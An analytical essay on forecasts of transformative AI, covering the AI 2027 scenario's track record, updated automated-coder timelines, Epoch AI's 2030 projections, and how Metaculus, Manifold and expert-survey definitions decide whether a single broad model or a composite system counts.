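In the *AI 2027* scenario, robots enter on a large scale in 2028, after superintelligence. Knowt's *AI 2027*, a set of unofficial study notes, gives their projected output as a million a month by the middle of that year, including specialised factory equipment. AI designs the robots, then has to wait for factories to build them. Steinhardt also expected physical skill to come last, but the scenario allows only a few months for a step that his forecast left uncertain even in 2030.

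### How closely events have followed the scenario

By August 2026, the authors judged that events had moved at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. They thought their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They considered the next section less accurate, because China had apparently not merged its AI companies' projects or made acquiring chips a national priority. Their largest error was about how much public attention AI would receive, at least by the survey they had chosen.

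Some of the scenario's details were too cautious. In the scenario, Agent-1 is bad at unfamiliar video games, but in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved most of the unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3. The scenario gives OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion for all of 2026, while Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone.

According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, if events are roughly following the scenario, Kokotajlo measures their pace relative to it and adjusts the remaining dates to match. The scenario has an automated coder by about January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75 per cent of that pace, reaching that point would take 21/0.75 = 28 months, until August 2027. At 60 per cent, it would take 35 months, until March 2028.

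The result of this method depends heavily on which measures are averaged. An earlier grading averaged 65 per cent, but AI's speed-up of research was only 17 per cent of the predicted value. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average. The scenario's later events depend mostly on the research speed-up, so the average made the scenario's central mechanism look closer to schedule than it was.

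#### The authors' dates for an automated coder

The forecasts behind the scenario moved later after it was published, then earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Time horizons had grown faster than he expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough that he cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one.

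Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August, on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development:

| Forecaster | 10 per cent chance by | Median | 90 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

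One of their methods extrapolates *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate, then

time remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that an automated coder corresponds to 20, with a doubling time of five months. That puts the automated coder 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months away, in May 2028. If uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the wait falls to 13 months. With 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it rises to 44 months. Disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today can therefore move the date by two and a half years.

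#### The update of November 2026

In November, METR published a report on the pace of development at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put this acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 per cent. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development substantially. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar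 work will arrive before 2028.

Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

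The METR estimate is also based on scores from well-defined tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it fully. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also thinks many people are only now reacting to information they could have used months ago.

The new dates change the forecast for speed much more than for form. None of the methods specifies whether the researcher is one model or several, and white-collar work doesn't require robots. The dates do affect the competition between designs, because faster AI research would leave less time for separately developed specialists to reach transformative ability first.

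### Epoch AI's forecast by field

*AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned from the research organisation Epoch AI, extends current trends instead of following characters or a single sequence of models. Epoch AI found no convincing reason why investment, chips, data and electricity could not keep growing on their current trends until 2030. If they did, the largest training runs would use about 10²⁹ operations, ten times Steinhardt's estimate. Epoch AI then projected progress in four fields from benchmarks on which AI was already improving.

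| Field | General research assistant by 2030 | Specialised predictor by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Builds complex scientific programs from a description in words | None |
| Mathematics | Turns a sketch of a proof into a formal one | None; the trends leave out systems such as AlphaProof |
| Molecular biology | Answers open-ended questions about laboratory procedures | Predicts how small molecules attach to proteins; less certain for pairs of proteins |
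| Weather | Helps to develop better methods | Improves forecasts, especially of rare events |

For each task, Epoch AI followed whichever kind of system was making progress, whether a broad model or a specialised one. Its picture of 2030 therefore contains both, much like the results of the contests described earlier.

The forecast extends existing trends, so it can't predict progress in skills that have not yet begun to improve. It is meant as a minimum, and in mathematics it was too low. Epoch AI gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which scaling had not yet helped much. Within a year, a general OpenAI chatbot had solved an 80-year-old problem set by Erdős.

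Epoch AI's estimate of the practical benefit is harder to score. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the report, predicts that research assistants will eventually make scientists 10 to 20 per cent more productive at the tasks they help with. A METR study of programmers in early 2026 found gains of 4 to 20 per cent, which fits the prediction, but METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated that their own output had risen by 300 per cent. They may be overestimating, and they have better models than most scientists.

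In the report, Epoch AI expects physical work in science to advance less than digital work. Drugs that regulators approve by 2030 will already have been in development in 2025, so few if any will have benefited from current AI tools. Epoch AI declined to predict when general intelligence will arrive, because benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI.

### What a scenario can and cannot establish

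A scenario can show that a sequence of events is consistent. *AI 2027* had to account for the chips OpenBrain would need to run all its copies of Agent-3, and concluded that 250,000 copies would take 6 per cent of the company's computing power. Its preparation included about 25 exercises in which people played out the events, and over 100 people commented on drafts. Work like this can reveal that a plan needs more chips than exist or that one step depends on another that comes later. It also produces dated claims that people can grade.

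But added detail can't make a story more probable. For any two events,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Readers tend to feel that added detail makes a scenario more likely, because a vivid explanation makes the outcome easier to imagine. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the particular goals his own scenario gives its AIs had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right, and he thought any other specific choice would have been unlikely too.

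Choosing the most likely next event at every step can also make a scenario too fast. Suppose a transformation needs three advances, one after another, and each has a 60 per cent chance of taking one year and a 40 per cent chance of taking four. A writer who always picks the likelier option will describe a three-year transformation, which has a 22 per cent chance. The most likely total is six years, with one of the advances taking four. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote their scenario one period at a time, but they say 2027 was separately their most likely year for AGI. Their median dates were later than 2027 even at the time.

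Researchers can avoid relying on one scenario by writing several. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, began its AI scenarios by listing the factors most likely to change the outcome, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the oil company Shell do in theirs. For the form of transformative AI, two useful factors would be how much skills transfer between fields and how much information is lost when one system passes work to another. High transfer and high information loss lead to one broad model, and the opposite conditions lead to specialists. The other two combinations have less obvious outcomes and might be more worth writing about.

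In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 delegates its work to copies of itself. The plot would hardly change if Agent-3 used specialised models instead, since they would write the same code and lead to the same successors. If the scenario's dates prove right, that will support its account of how AI speeds up AI research, but it will be weak evidence about how many kinds of model did the work.

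## Forecasting questions, markets and expert surveys

Forecasting websites and surveys combine the judgements of many people, whereas a scenario reflects those of a few authors. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities, which the site combines into a community forecast. On Manifold, they bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. Most of these forecasts are about when AI will reach a given milestone. They are relevant to the form of AI mainly because of their resolution criteria, since some questions count only a single system, or only one with robotic skill, and others count any machine.

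### "Weakly general" and "general" AI

Two Metaculus questions have each drawn nearly 2,000 forecasters. The easier one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily:

- Hold a text conversation well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges mistake for a person.
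- Score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "the cup didn't fit in the box because it was too big", where only common sense shows what "it" means.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

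The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened seven months later. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose the machine and can send it pictures and sound.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware. Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 used a similar task.
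- Average at least 90 per cent on a large set of exam-style questions, with at least 75 per cent in every subject.
- Solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer to each.

Both questions count only a "single unified software system", so a collection of parts that each specialise in one test doesn't qualify. The system must be able, for example, to explain its answer to an exam question or name the objects it sees while it plays the game or builds the car.

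That excludes a program that simply forwards each test to a different specialist. It is less clear whether a composite system like Google's robots would be excluded, because their reasoning model could describe progress on the model car, and the criteria require that kind of integration. The question's author and two AI experts would vote on a disputed case.

A unified system also doesn't have to be broad. The criteria allow a company to fine-tune one network on these particular tests, and that network might be poor at everything else. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves according to whether the market's creator will feel comfortable calling the system that meets the criteria AGI. In April 2026 its seven traders put the chance that the creator won't at 76 per cent.

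### Why robots don't explain the whole gap

The median is the date by which the community gives the event a 50% chance of happening. Both medians have moved a lot within a year.

| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

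Only the harder question involves a robot, but the questions also differ in all their other tests, so the gap does not measure only the extra time that robots need. A two-hour test with hostile judges is much harder than an ordinary chatbot contest. The exam requirement is also stricter than it looks, because some of the official answers are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reported that 57 per cent of the virology questions it checked contained some kind of error, so a model that knew virology perfectly might score below 75 per cent in that subject. *Montezuma's Revenge* appears only in the easier question, so a system could in principle pass the harder set of tests first.

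Requiring several tests at once also delays the date, even if no single test is especially hard. If each test has a chance *F*(*t*) of being passed by time *t*, and the tests are independent, the chance that a system has passed all *n* of them is

*F*(*t*)ⁿ.

Suppose only the Turing test and the model car test are still in doubt, and that each is equally likely, independently of the other, to be passed at any time in the ten years from the start of 2027. The median date for passing each test is the start of 2032. The median date for having passed both is 10 × √0.5 ≈ 7.1 years after the start of 2027, in early 2034. Requiring both tests adds two years, even though neither is expected to take longer than the other. Real progress on the two tests is probably correlated, which would make the delay smaller.

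Another Metaculus forecast makes the robotics reading look even stranger. In October, 357 forecasters gave a median of 28.1 months between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the AI that can build a model car. Strictly speaking, medians can't be added like this, and the groups of forecasters differ, but taken together the forecasts allow for a superintelligence that has not yet demonstrated it can build a model car.

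The forecast date also depends on how forecasts are combined. Manifold's copy of the harder question has the same criteria, but in April 2026 its 23 traders gave an expected date in 2036. An expected date is an average, so a few very late possibilities push it back much further than they would a median. To measure the delay from robotics, a platform would have to ask the same people two questions that differed only in the car requirement.

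### Deep learning and transformers

Forecasters on Metaculus are very confident that the first AGI will be based on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* (2020) had a median forecast of 95 per cent from 274 forecasters in November 2025. A year earlier, the median was the same among 267 forecasters, but the mean was 84.8 per cent, so a minority must have given much lower figures. For example, the mean would be about that level if 16 per cent of forecasters said 30 per cent and the rest said 95 per cent.

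This forecast gives almost no evidence on whether the first transformative systems will be one broad model or many specialised ones, because Cotra's scientist model, AlphaFold, the weather networks and a thousand specialist models connected by a router would all count as deep learning.

Two Manifold markets are more specific about the network's design. One of them, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, stood at 44 per cent in February 2026. A hybrid design counts as a transformer if attention, the transformer's mechanism, does more than half the work of passing information between tokens. If the system combines several models, only the one that does most of the reasoning and planning counts. For example, if a language model ran a drug search and AlphaFold supplied the protein structures, the market would resolve on the language model's design. The market can therefore resolve the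 same way for one broad model and for a large team of models.

Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* does require a unified system, and it stood at 31 per cent in the same month. Only eight people had traded in it. Its definition of a transformer allows added memory or other kinds of layer, as long as attention remains "at its core". One reader objected that a system made of several transformers and other parts may have no core.

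The figure for robots could be lower because traders expect robotic AGI to arrive later, leaving more time for someone to invent a successor to the transformer. With eight traders, one or two careless bets could just as easily explain it. The 95 per cent and the 44 per cent are compatible, because a successor to the transformer would probably still be a deep neural network.

### Markets on one model and on teams of agents

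Manifold's *When will a single AI system demonstrate autonomous expert-level performance* is the most precise about the system's form. One model must do complete professional jobs at expert level in at least three very different fields, such as software, scientific research and law. It must use the same weights in every field, with no fine-tuning for any of them, and independent experts must judge its work without knowing who or what produced it. In May 2026, nine traders put the chance at 46 per cent before October 2028 and 56 per cent before December 2032.

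This is a forecast of when one broad model will be an expert in several fields. It doesn't show whether the traders expect a composite system to reach that level sooner. Comparing this market's price with that of a matching market without the condition about weights would show how much the traders thought that condition delayed success.

One very small market compares the two kinds of system, but its condition is easy to meet. Manifold's *Will a multi-agent AI system publicly outperform a solo frontier model* would resolve yes if two or more cooperating agents beat the best single model on any recognised benchmark before July 2026. Three people had traded, and the market probability was 89 per cent. One trader pointed to Microsoft's MDASH, a system of more than 100 agents. It scored 88.45 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding weaknesses in software, compared with 83.1 per cent for Anthropic's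 Mythos alone.

A hundred copies of one broad model would satisfy these rules, so the high price is no evidence for separately trained specialists. The rules also don't require the single model to get as much computing power as the team. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Epoch AI acknowledges the cost of running teams but expects many valuable tasks, especially in coding, to justify it. It gives no probability, and its argument about how agents work together doesn't settle whether they come from one network.

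No large forecasting platform or survey appears to have included a direct question on whether the first transformative AI will be one broad model or a composite system. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project came close to providing a framework for forecasting this. In their 2022 summary report, Clarke, Cottier and colleagues mapped several routes to high-level machine intelligence, including scaled-up deep learning, hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs, and simulated brains. Their software could take a probability for each route, but they published the map without expert estimates of those probabilities. The routes also differ mainly in method, so such estimates would still not show how many models the first system would contain.

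### Surveys of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5).

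These dates are almost 20 years later than Metaculus' November 2030, even though their definition leaves out nearly all physical work and Metaculus' requires an AI to assemble a model car. The range of work probably explains much of the gap. The AI has to build the model car only once, while "every mainly non-physical occupation" includes judges, therapists and head teachers. The forecasts also come from different people and were made at different times.

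Their track records suggest that the later dates may be too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd found that he had underestimated it too. These results don't show who is right about form, because the scoring didn't cover it.

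*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023 with 2,778 respondents. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others forecast when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

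An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better and cheaper at every task should also be able to take over every occupation, and the two dates should be almost the same. Respondents received one wording or the other at random, so the 69-year gap comes from the wording rather than from who answered. Those who forecast occupations began by considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought more obstacles to mind. This gap between the wordings is more than 15 times as large as the gap between the two Metaculus medians in July.

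Both wordings include physical work, and neither requires one system. A separate machine for each of a million tasks would be enough.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in March 2025 that included a question closer to method. Of its 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is consistent with the 95 per cent for deep learning, since a neural network could reach AGI after several new ideas. The result is harder to apply to form, because someone who expected AGI to come from a team of today's language models with better tools might call that either scaling or a new approach. Reinforcement learning on long tasks has also become a much larger part of "current approaches" since the survey.

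### Definitions that settle the answer in advance

Set side by side, the questions that forecasters have answered require very different things.

| Question | One unified system? | Physical ability? | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | Yes | No | Median September 2027 | About 1,800 | October 2026 |
| Metaculus: general AI | Yes | Yes, the model car | Median November 2030 | About 1,900 | October 2026 |
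| Manifold: copy of the general AI question | Yes | Yes, the model car | Expected date in 2036 | 23 | April 2026 |
| Barnett: first AGI based on deep learning | Not stated | Not stated | 95 per cent | 274 | November 2025 |
| Manifold: first AGI a transformer | No | Not stated | 44 per cent | Not shown | February 2026 |
| Manifold: first robotic AGI transformer-like | Yes | Yes | 31 per cent | 8 | February 2026 |
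| Manifold: expert in three or more fields | Yes, with the same weights | No | 56 per cent before December 2032 | 9 | May 2026 |
| Manifold: team of agents beats the best single model | No | No | 89 per cent | 3 | Mid-2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | Not stated | Very little | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Expert panel | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts: every task | No | Yes | 50 per cent by 2047 | 2,778 in the whole survey | Late 2023 |
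| AI Impacts: every occupation | No | Yes | 50 per cent by 2116 | 2,778 in the whole survey | Late 2023 |
| AI association: scaling current approaches to AGI | Not stated | Not stated | 76 per cent say unlikely or very unlikely | 475 | Published March 2025 |

The two questions with the most forecasters count only a unified system, so their forecasts don't show whether forecasters expect the first general AI to be unified. Suppose that in 2029 a language model, a protein predictor and a robot controller from three different companies run a drug laboratory without human scientists, and this changes medicine. That would go a long way towards meeting Karnofsky's science condition. But the Metaculus judges could reasonably decide that the three parts were cobbled together, and both questions would stay open. If one network then passed the tests in 2031, Metaculus would record a unified system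 as the first general AI, because the rules had excluded the earlier combination.

Two people who agree about when a unified system will pass the tests can therefore submit the same date to Metaculus, even if one thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a composite system will transform the world first and the other puts that chance at 10 per cent.

The definition used in a forecast can similarly determine whether the first system to qualify has a robot body. If the definition covers only desk work, that system will probably not have one.

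The scoring rule in Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* also means that the first system to qualify will have a fairly even profile. The definition, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has ten categories of mental ability worth ten points each, and a system needs more than 95 points. A system that scores zero on long-term memory can reach at most 90, even if it is superhuman at everything else. In December 2025, the market's 11 traders put the chance at 44 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2032. A highly uneven AI researcher of the kind described in *AI 2027* could transform AI research before then without ever qualifying.

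A more informative question would specify the AI's effect on the world but not its form. For instance, the question could be whether the first AI to meet Karnofsky's science condition would still meet it if engineers switched off every separately trained model except the largest. Forecasters would then have to give a probability for one broad model.
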